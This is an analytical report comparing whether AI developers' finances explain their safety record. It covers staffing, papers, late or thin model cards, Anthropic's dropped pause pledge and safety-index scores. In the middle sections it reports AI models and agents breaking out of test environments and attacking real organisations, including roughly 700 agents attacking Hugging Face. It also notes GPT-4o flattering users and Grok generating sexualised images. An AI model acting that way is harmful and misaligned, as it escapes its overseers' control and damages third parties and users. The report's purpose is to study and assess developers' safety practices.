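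Safety researchers also choose employers for reasons unrelated to the company's finances. Fortune (2025) reported that Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive might be helping rivals recruit. A company's safety headcount can therefore change without any change in its finances, because of its reputation or because it closes a safety team.

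A developer also needs people to put its safety framework into practice, and the survey answers on this slightly support the prediction. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Meta and Anthropic said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a framework with few requirements is easier to complete.

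### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to Mint. The 20% pledge is the only stated budget for safety computing at any of the five developers that outsiders can compare with what happened later.

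The closure ended the arrangement long before it could have become permanent. It does not establish how much computing power the team received before it closed, or how much OpenAI's other safety teams received afterwards. Leike's criticism suggests that products took priority, but competition can cause that as easily as a shortage of cash. Google DeepMind and Meta have also made no similar pledge to compare with OpenAI's.

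The promise would have been expensive to keep. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025. These figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. If all of that paid for computing, a fifth of it would have been about $3.4 billion, or roughly a quarter of OpenAI's revenue.

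A percentage also means little unless the company says what it is a percentage of. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If it had reserved 20% of the 2025 amount for safety, about $470 million, and reserved the same sum a year later, the share would have fallen to about 5% without any cut in safety funding. Anthropic uses computing power both to develop models and to run Claude for customers, so 20% of the total would be a much larger commitment than 20% of what it uses for research.

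### Safety papers

Papers are easier to count than staff or chips. The Future of Life Institute uses a collection of papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The collection contains research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from people misusing AI or from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. It excludes system cards, research that makes models more capable, and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

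| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Average of the cash-rich companies** | 6.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of the cash-constrained companies** | 3.0 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 24.7 |

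The two original groups have almost identical averages. In a permutation test, five of the ten possible pairs of companies have an average at least as high as Google DeepMind and Meta, so the division into cash-rich and cash-constrained companies does not explain how many papers they published. The differences within each group are much larger. Google DeepMind published more than four times as many papers as Meta, and Anthropic published 46 while xAI published none.

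The yearly figures don't follow the companies' finances either. In 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all clearly depended on investors, they published almost twice as many papers on average as the cash-rich pair, because of Anthropic's 20. Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, when Alphabet had plenty of spare cash. It then published seven papers in the first five months of 2026, a faster pace than in any of the previous years, as Alphabet's free cash flow was turning negative. The numbers are small, and the change of compilers in mid-2025 may have affected them.

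*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The institute's collection has only 123 papers from the five developers. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which left out xAI but included Microsoft and six universities, and from a start date three years earlier. The larger count also includes work on reliability, which a company might do mainly to improve its products. The paper found that companies' research increasingly focused on testing and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend.

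### Papers per employee

A larger company would be expected to publish more papers, so the table divides each company's paper count by its rough staff number above, assuming 4,000 employees each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and 3,000 at Anthropic.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers since 2023 | 46 | 28 | 40 | Anthropic |
| Papers since 2023 per 1,000 employees | 15 | 7 | 10 | Anthropic |
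| The same, with 5,000 employees at Anthropic | 9 | 7 | 10 | Google DeepMind |
| The same, with 3,000 at Anthropic and only half of Google DeepMind's staff | 15 | 7 | 20 | Google DeepMind |
| Papers since 2025 per 1,000 employees | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | Anthropic |

The figure of 5,000 employees at Anthropic comes from its prospectus. Comparing it with the other companies' staff numbers for March is unfair to Anthropic, because it includes several months of extra hiring at only that company. One row counts only half of Google DeepMind's staff because some of its employees do scientific research, such as work on protein folding, instead of developing Gemini. The half is an invented figure, but Google DeepMind would overtake Anthropic if fewer than about 2,600 of its 4,000 employees worked on general-purpose AI.

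OpenAI comes last in every row, while Anthropic is always first or second. Both were burning cash for most of the period, so a shortage of money cannot explain the difference between them. xAI would rank below all three on every measure because it published no papers in the collection. Meta is harder to place because many of its employees work on social networks and advertising, and there is no confirmed figure for how many develop its AI models.

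Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger when safety papers are divided by spending instead of staff. OpenAI published nine in 2025, or one for every $3.8 billion of its costs. Anthropic published 20, and would have had to spend about $76 billion that year for its rate to be as low. It spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, and computing was its largest expense in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. But this measure favours any company that spends little, whatever it does about safety.

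### What counts as safety spending

Much safety work also improves the product. The Future of Life Institute therefore asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, from research on the fundamental problems of future models. Because customers pay mainly for product safety, a company short of cash could move people from research on future models to product safety and still report the same number of safety staff.

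Some costs in Anthropic's prospectus are hard to classify. The company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. The revenue lost to such a delay would not appear in a safety budget. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society. That money addresses possible harm from AI, but it does not pay for testing Claude before a release.

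Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Cutting off these customers would be expensive. It would be only partly a safety measure, because they probably include competitors who train their own models on Claude's answers.

Grants to outside researchers are easier to identify but small. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million, about 0.02% of its 2025 costs, to an alignment research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and an Anthropic programme that pays and mentors outside researchers for four months, but it found no dedicated grants for outside safety researchers at Meta or xAI. A lack of cash is unlikely to be the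 reason at Meta.

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as one of its main areas. If even a tenth of that counted as OpenAI's own safety spending, it would far exceed the $7.5 million. But the foundation's wealth includes a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $130 billion in 2025, so how much it can give depends partly on the value of those shares, not only on the company's cash.

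Headcounts and paper counts are also poor measures of how important the work is. According to Mint, one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. Paper counts also depend on what each company chooses to publish and in what form. In December 2025 OpenAI started a blog for safety research still in progress, and a collection made up almost entirely of papers may miss much of that research.

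### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

The institute's survey question about staff would be a good start if the companies answered it. Each company would need to report, on the same date every year, how many people work on its AI models and how many work full-time on safety, with product safety and research on future models counted separately. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would need to report only on their AI divisions. An outside auditor would need to check the figures, because a company can easily inflate its safety count by changing job titles.

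The most useful figure would be safety research's share of the computing power used for research, excluding what serves customers. Companies would also have to give the total, so that a smaller share of a growing budget would not be mistaken for a cut. Figures for several years would show how spending changed as a company's finances changed. At Anthropic, they would show whether safety received a larger share of staff and computing power in 2026, after the shortage of cash had ended, than in 2025.

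## Incidents and missing safety reports in both groups

Several well-documented lapses are similar enough to compare between the two original groups. In 2025, four of the five developers released models with late, thin or missing safety reports. In 2026, models from four of them entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Regulators, journalists and bereaved families have also accused several of the companies of harming users.

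### What the companies had promised

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all five developers (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) among them. The companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, report publicly on its abilities and limitations, and explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

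These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline or minimum length for a model's report. They cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. One of the 2023 White House commitments, which xAI did not sign, was more specific. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes a pledge by Google and other companies to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

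### Google and Meta in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini gave a different reason for the missing card, that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by the campaign group PauseAI.

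Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, and promised in it a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April it added the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. The longer report appeared in late June. Google had written in a blog post that it tested its most advanced models for such abilities "prior to their release", but CNBC found that it later deleted those four words.

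*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 that called the delay a breach of trust. PauseAI, which published the letter, argues more narrowly in its timeline that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. It also argues that Google plainly broke its promise to explain the role of governments, because in April the company would not tell reporters whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied to the letter that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute was among the model's testers, but it did not give the dates of those tests.

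Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 (*Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*) and published its model card on time, but the card lacked detail. Besides the Seoul promise, Meta had its own safety framework from February, which set out evaluations to help determine who could have access to a model (Meta, 2025). In the card, Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, but it gave no results, and the Future of Life Institute still found none in July. Nolan and Kahn reported criticism of the card's length and detail, and their report included no reply from Meta. The missing results matter more for Llama 4 than they would for Gemini, because developers can download Llama 4 and Meta cannot take it back if someone later finds a danger.

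### OpenAI and xAI in 2025

OpenAI published a system card for o3, its newest reasoning model in April 2025, but METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had less time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini than with earlier models. METR also could not see the models' internal reasoning, and concluded that it could not robustly assess their abilities. Critics pointed to reports that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

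OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told CNBC that testing took less time because it had become more efficient. A spokesperson said the company had assigned more people and computing power to it. Both statements could be true, but efficiency does not explain why METR lacked information it needed. The Seoul commitments don't specify how long a test must last, so the shorter testing did not clearly break them.

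In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report on it. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the wording of both promises. Google had similarly claimed that a publicly available model fell outside the category that required a report. OpenAI's closest match to Google's lapse came earlier that year, when it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card.

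xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card. The company did not answer when the author of Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about five weeks after Nolan's article. It was the company's first, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

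By then xAI had also missed its own deadline for a safety framework, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported in May. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published the framework in August and soon broke it by releasing the programming model Grok Code Fast 1. xAI later reported more in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

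The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the cards available in mid-2025. The last column counts four kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and deception.

| Model | Original grouping | Pages in the card | Pages on dangerous abilities | Kinds of risk tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cash-rich | 17 | 8 | 4 |
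| Meta's Llama 4 | Cash-rich | 14.5 | 1 | 2, without results |
| OpenAI's o3 | Cash-constrained | 31.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus | Cash-constrained | 122 | 36 | 4 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Cash-constrained | No card | 0 | None reported |

The cash-rich companies averaged 4.5 pages on dangerous abilities, and the cash-constrained ones averaged 17.3. In a permutation test, eight of the ten possible pairs of companies average at least 4.5 pages, so the result does not support the idea that richer companies report more. Page counts are a crude measure, though. The cards for o3 and Claude each cover two models, and the comparison does not include Google's longer June report.

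Google's case is the more informative of the two cash-rich ones because its motive is partly documented. In February 2025, its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He asked staff to test ideas faster and complained that Google's products had too many filters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had billions of dollars of spare cash at the time, so its managers wanted to hurry because of competition, not a shortage of money.

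### Models that entered other organisations' systems

Developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, normally against simulated targets. In 2026 some of these tests reached real ones.

The first case to become public was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta announced in early August that one of its models had entered another organisation's systems, according to a BBC report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*.

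Google was the last company to confirm an incident, saying on 18 September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the story that day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

Many of these cases involved the same contractor, an Israeli testing firm called Irregular. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported the connection on 11 August. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed, after Google's announcement, that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet.

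The attack on Hugging Face was probably separate. Irregular did not mention it in its statement, and OpenAI seems to have traced it before Irregular notified anyone. Reports also differ on when the other cases happened. Constantin places them in May, but TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* dates those at the other developers to July, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's went back to April.

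### Why a shared failure points away from cash

A shortage of cash cannot explain the failures at Google and Meta if neither was short of cash. It could still explain the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic if those had a different cause, but Irregular attributes all four breaches to one fault. The breaches are therefore closer to one observation than to four, and they provide little evidence about how a company's finances affect safety.

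The developers are still partly responsible, because they chose the contractor and could have checked its work. Constantin treats the affair more as a failure to manage a supplier than as evidence about the models. A company short of money might check its suppliers less carefully, but Google had plenty of money and still learned of the problem only when Irregular reported it, about two months after it happened. Anthropic was also no longer clearly short of cash by then.

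The companies giving this explanation have an interest in it, since Irregular would rather have made one mistake than four and the developers would rather the mistake were Irregular's. Google also says that its model stopped in all three cases, which TechRadar contrasts with the incidents at other developers. If that is accurate, the same fault in the test system affected all the companies, but their models behaved differently afterwards. Differences in training or in the particular tests could explain this.

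The Hugging Face attack fits the prediction better. It happened at OpenAI, the developer that most clearly depended on new money, and no similar attack is known at a cash-rich company. It was also unusually large. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI later paused some of its training. But this is one case, and more can go wrong when a developer tests over a thousand agents at once, whatever its finances.

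### Harm to users

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Safer rules would have cost almost nothing to write, so Meta did not lack the money for this precaution. Stricter rules might have made the chatbots less popular with some users, a commercial concern even for rich companies.

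Dataconomy reported in May 2025 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photos on request. xAI had about eight months to act on this known problem before Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images, including images of children. Grok also praised Hitler in July 2025, and xAI apologised. xAI was burning cash throughout this period, but its choice to market a chatbot with few restrictions explains these cases at least as well as a shortage of money does.

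OpenAI and Google both face wrongful-death lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute, which added an indicator for major incidents to its 2026 index, describes a growing number of claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm. A product with more users will be involved in more such cases even if it is no more dangerous. Lawyers also have more reason to sue a company that can pay, which could make a rich company look worse than a poor one with the same record.

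OpenAI has admitted a related mistake. Before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, citing risks to mental health among other concerns. More money for tests would not have prevented the mistake, because testing had already produced a warning.

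### The cases by group and type

| Type of case | Google DeepMind (cash-rich) | Meta (cash-rich) | OpenAI (cash-constrained) | Anthropic (cash-constrained) | xAI (cash-constrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and testing, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: card 22 days late, full report after three months | Llama 4: card without test results | Deep Research: card weeks late; o3: less time for outside testers; GPT-4.1: no card | None reported | Grok 3: no card found; Grok 4: card more than a month late; framework late, then broken |
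| Unauthorised access during tests, 2026 | Three companies, through Irregular | One organisation, through Irregular | Hugging Face; other cases through Irregular | Three organisations, through Irregular; a fourth case disclosed in September | None reported |
| Harm to users | Wrongful-death suits | Chatbot rules on minors | Wrongful-death suits; GPT-4o update | None reported | Sexualised images; antisemitic posts |

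Both groups appear in every row of the table. The cash-constrained group has more entries, but it also has more companies, and xAI and OpenAI account for most of its entries in the first and last rows. The table leaves out harm to people who don't use the products. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

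Four of the five companies, including both cash-rich ones, had some problem with a safety report or a test in 2025. Two companies picked at random from the five would both be among those four 60% of the time, so the inclusion of both cash-rich companies means little. It shows only that having plenty of cash did not prevent such a lapse.

### Why counts are not rates

The table counts cases, but the prediction is about rates. Missing reports should be divided by the number of models released, cases of unauthorised access by the number of tests, and cases of harm to users by the number of users or the time they spend with the product. Outsiders know few of these numbers for the five developers.

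It is unclear what counts as one incident. Google's three break-ins could count as three incidents, one incident at Google, or a quarter of Irregular's one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that misbehaved.

Whatever the unit, outsiders see only the incidents that a company notices and then discloses:

disclosed incidents = tests × true incident rate × share noticed × share disclosed

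In this invented example, developer A tests its models often and examines the results carefully. Developer B runs fewer tests, overlooks half of its incidents and discloses half of those it notices.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a year | 3,000 | 500 |
| True incident rate | 1% | 4% |
| Incidents | 30 | 20 |
| Incidents noticed | 27 | 10 |
| Incidents disclosed | 27 | 5 |
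| Disclosed incidents per 100 tests | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Developer A has more incidents than developer B, although its true incident rate is a quarter as high. News reports would show 27 incidents for A and 5 for B, making A look more than five times as bad. Dividing these counts by the number of tests would make the two look almost equally safe, which corrects only part of the error. To find the fourfold difference, we would also need to know how many incidents each developer had overlooked or kept quiet.

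The Irregular cases are a real example. At the start of September 2026, a count of the companies involved would have included two of the three cash-constrained companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) and one of the two cash-rich ones (Meta). It would have missed Google, which had known about its own cases since late July. By 19 September the count included Google, which reversed the comparison even though no new breach had occurred.

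Outside testing can distort the comparison in the same way. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests. Anthropic replied that the tests did not represent its production models, and OpenAI said they did not reflect how the public typically uses its AI. If the institute tested these two companies' models more thoroughly than others, the companies would look worse for having accepted more scrutiny.

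Disclosure may also depend on money, which could distort a comparison of cash-rich and cash-constrained companies. A company seeking investors has a reason to keep quiet about a failure, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public must warn buyers about serious risks. Attack of the Fanboy reports that some experts questioned the timing of the 2026 disclosures because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. A change in the number of disclosed incidents around a fundraising round could therefore reflect a change in openness rather than safety.

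### When a company says nothing

Failing to publish a promised safety report is itself a lapse, as with Grok 4. The missing report does not mean that xAI ran no tests, since Hendrycks said it had run some. A lack of disclosed incidents is harder to interpret, because the company may have had none, failed to notice them or kept them secret.

xAI has disclosed no case of unauthorised access. It is unclear whether Irregular tested its models at all, and the survey that xAI did not return might have revealed more about its testing. Counting xAI as having had no incidents would reward it for saying little, while assuming that it must have had one would be a guess.

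It is safer to work out the result both with and without an undisclosed incident at xAI. Both cash-rich companies had at least one case of unauthorised access in 2026. Two of the three cash-constrained companies did if xAI had none, and all three did if xAI had one. Either way, the share of companies affected is no higher in the cash-constrained group, so neither possibility supports the prediction on this measure. This method cannot show which group had more incidents per test, because that would require the number of tests at all five companies.

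## The same company before and after its finances changed

Comparing Anthropic with Meta makes it hard to isolate the effect of money, because the companies also differ in other ways, such as what their founders wanted and what they sell. Comparing Anthropic in 2025 with Anthropic in 2026 avoids much of this problem. Dario Amodei ran the company in both years, and it kept much of its culture, while its finances changed completely. If a shortage of cash had been causing safety lapses at Anthropic, they should have become rarer once it had more money.

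The finances of four of the five developers changed greatly in 2026. Anthropic's operations began to bring in cash, and xAI gained a parent company with other income. OpenAI's expected cash burn rose far above its earlier forecast, and Meta's free cash flow turned negative. Google DeepMind's position changed the least because its parent, Alphabet, had very large reserves, although Alphabet also spent more than it took in.

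### How difference-in-differences works

Other things changed between 2025 and 2026 as well. Models became more capable, and some governments began to require safety frameworks. Either could alter any developer's safety record, whatever its finances. Difference-in-differences removes such common trends by subtracting the change at a second company, B, whose finances stayed the same, from the change at company A:

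effect of the money = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer A has 4 lapses per ten releases while it is short of cash and 5 after the shortage ends. Over the same period, developer B, which always had plenty of money, goes from 2 lapses to 5. If whatever added 3 lapses at B affected A equally, A would have gone from 4 to 7 had it stayed short of cash. It rose only to 5, so the estimated effect of the money is 1 − 3 = −2, or two fewer lapses per ten releases. Someone looking only at A's record might have concluded that the money made it less safe.

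This calculation assumes that A and B would have changed by the same amount if A's finances had not improved. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they usually check whether A and B changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The calculation also assumes that A's money did not affect B, and that researchers used the same measure before and after.

The injury studies covered many workplaces, but this comparison has only one AI company on each side. Its estimate of the effect of the change in finances therefore also includes the effects of anything else that happened to either company in the same months. For example, Meta changed the leadership of its AI work, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noticed a shift in its attitude to risk afterwards.

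### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

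Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had done little about AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost, and Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

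None of these explanations mentions a shortage of money, although a company preparing to sell shares would have good reason not to mention one. Anthropic did warn that stricter safeguards might be more expensive than its existing ones for dangerous models, known as ASL-3, which it had introduced at a reasonable cost. But its main example was a standard of protection against the most capable government hackers. The research organisation RAND considers this standard impossible to meet for now and expects that meeting it would take help from national security agencies, so more money alone would not have been enough.

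A shortage of cash also explains the timing poorly. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when its operations were using up cash. It dropped the pledge nine months later, during the first half-year in which its operations brought in more cash than they used. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that February, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

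However, Anthropic had also loosened its policy while it was short of money. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons both times. It said that frequent evaluations had left too little time for better ones, and that theft by insiders added little to the risks the safeguards addressed. A supporter of the financial explanation could still see these changes as savings, but in that case Anthropic weakened its requirements both before and after its finances improved.

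It is debatable whether dropping the pledge counts as a safety lapse. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The next version extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had always been conditional, though Anthropic let many people believe otherwise. The company kept its existing safeguards and changed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, so it weakened the commitment, which is less serious than breaking it.

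The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. Anthropic will wait if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, meaning one that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has shown that it has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition depends on how much money Anthropic has.

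### What Anthropic did once it had money

Anthropic did not restore the pledge after raising money in May 2026. By 8 July it had revised its policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Future of Life Institute was still urging the company that month to reverse the change.

Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would embed outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also reported a claim that Anthropic would lose to its competitors if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic had enough cash by then to survive months of delay, so fear of falling behind explains its reluctance to slow down alone better than a shortage of money does.

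Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its published safety goals, as Williams and Freund suggested. Either would have cost little compared with a pause, and the budget should have become easier to set aside as the company's finances improved. But Anthropic described the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's research on biological risks offers another before-and-after comparison. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) credited Anthropic with the only human uplift trials in this area. A year later, when Anthropic had far more money, it had not run one on its flagship model. It had still supported an extensive laboratory trial, but wrote that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. The obstacle was how fast new models arrived, which extra money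 cannot fix and may make worse.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

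Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal judge largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The company warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and put off customers, however the case ended.

Anthropic's finances were practically the same when it made the two decisions, so the amount of cash it had cannot explain why it gave up one restraint and accepted losses to keep another. One likely explanation is that a pause would have held back the whole company while its competitors carried on, whereas the refusal at first put only its government business at risk.

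A shortage of cash could still have changed Anthropic's decision. Its revenue was growing quickly in early 2026, and it might have accepted the Pentagon's terms a year earlier if it had needed the contract to survive. There is no known similar demand from 2025 to compare. The dispute was also about how a customer could use the models, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic tested them properly.

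### xAI and Meta in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded all five developers in three consecutive editions of its index. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, three months before SpaceX bought xAI. The next edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, four months after the purchase.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | First change | Second change |
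|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.32 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.04 | +0.22 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.06 | −0.52 |

xAI fell from a D to an F, while Meta rose from a D to a D+. The difference-in-differences is

(0.65 − 1.17) − (1.32 − 1.10) = −0.52 − 0.22 = −0.74

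This number is negative, equivalent to a fall of about two and a half grading steps in every domain. It should have been positive if joining a richer parent had made xAI safer. The parallel trends assumption looks reasonable for this pair because their scores changed by almost the same amount between the first two editions, though one earlier interval is a weak check.

The difference depends on which company xAI is compared with. It is −0.45 when Google DeepMind is used instead of Meta. The three Chinese companies in both editions had low scores, like xAI, and fell by 0.30 on average. Compared with them, xAI's difference shrinks to −0.22. DeepSeek, which did not go through a merger, fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI.

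Anthropic and OpenAI provide a second test. Anthropic's finances improved between the two editions, while OpenAI was heading for a much larger cash burn than it had planned. Their scores hardly moved, and the difference-in-differences is +0.02. Across both tests, the scores of Anthropic and xAI, whose finances improved, fell by an average of 0.27, while those of OpenAI and Meta rose by an average of 0.10. There are six ways to choose two of the four companies as the ones whose finances improved, and five of the six support the prediction at least as well as the real pair does.

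### How far the grades are comparable

Between December and July, the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and the other on military use. xAI already had an F in that domain, so the new indicators can explain only a small part of its fall. They may have contributed to Meta's drop from D+ to D− there, in which case the overall score understates Meta's improvement elsewhere.

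Participation in the institute's survey also changed. xAI returned it in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Both changes move the result in the observed direction, mainly through the governance and information-sharing domains.

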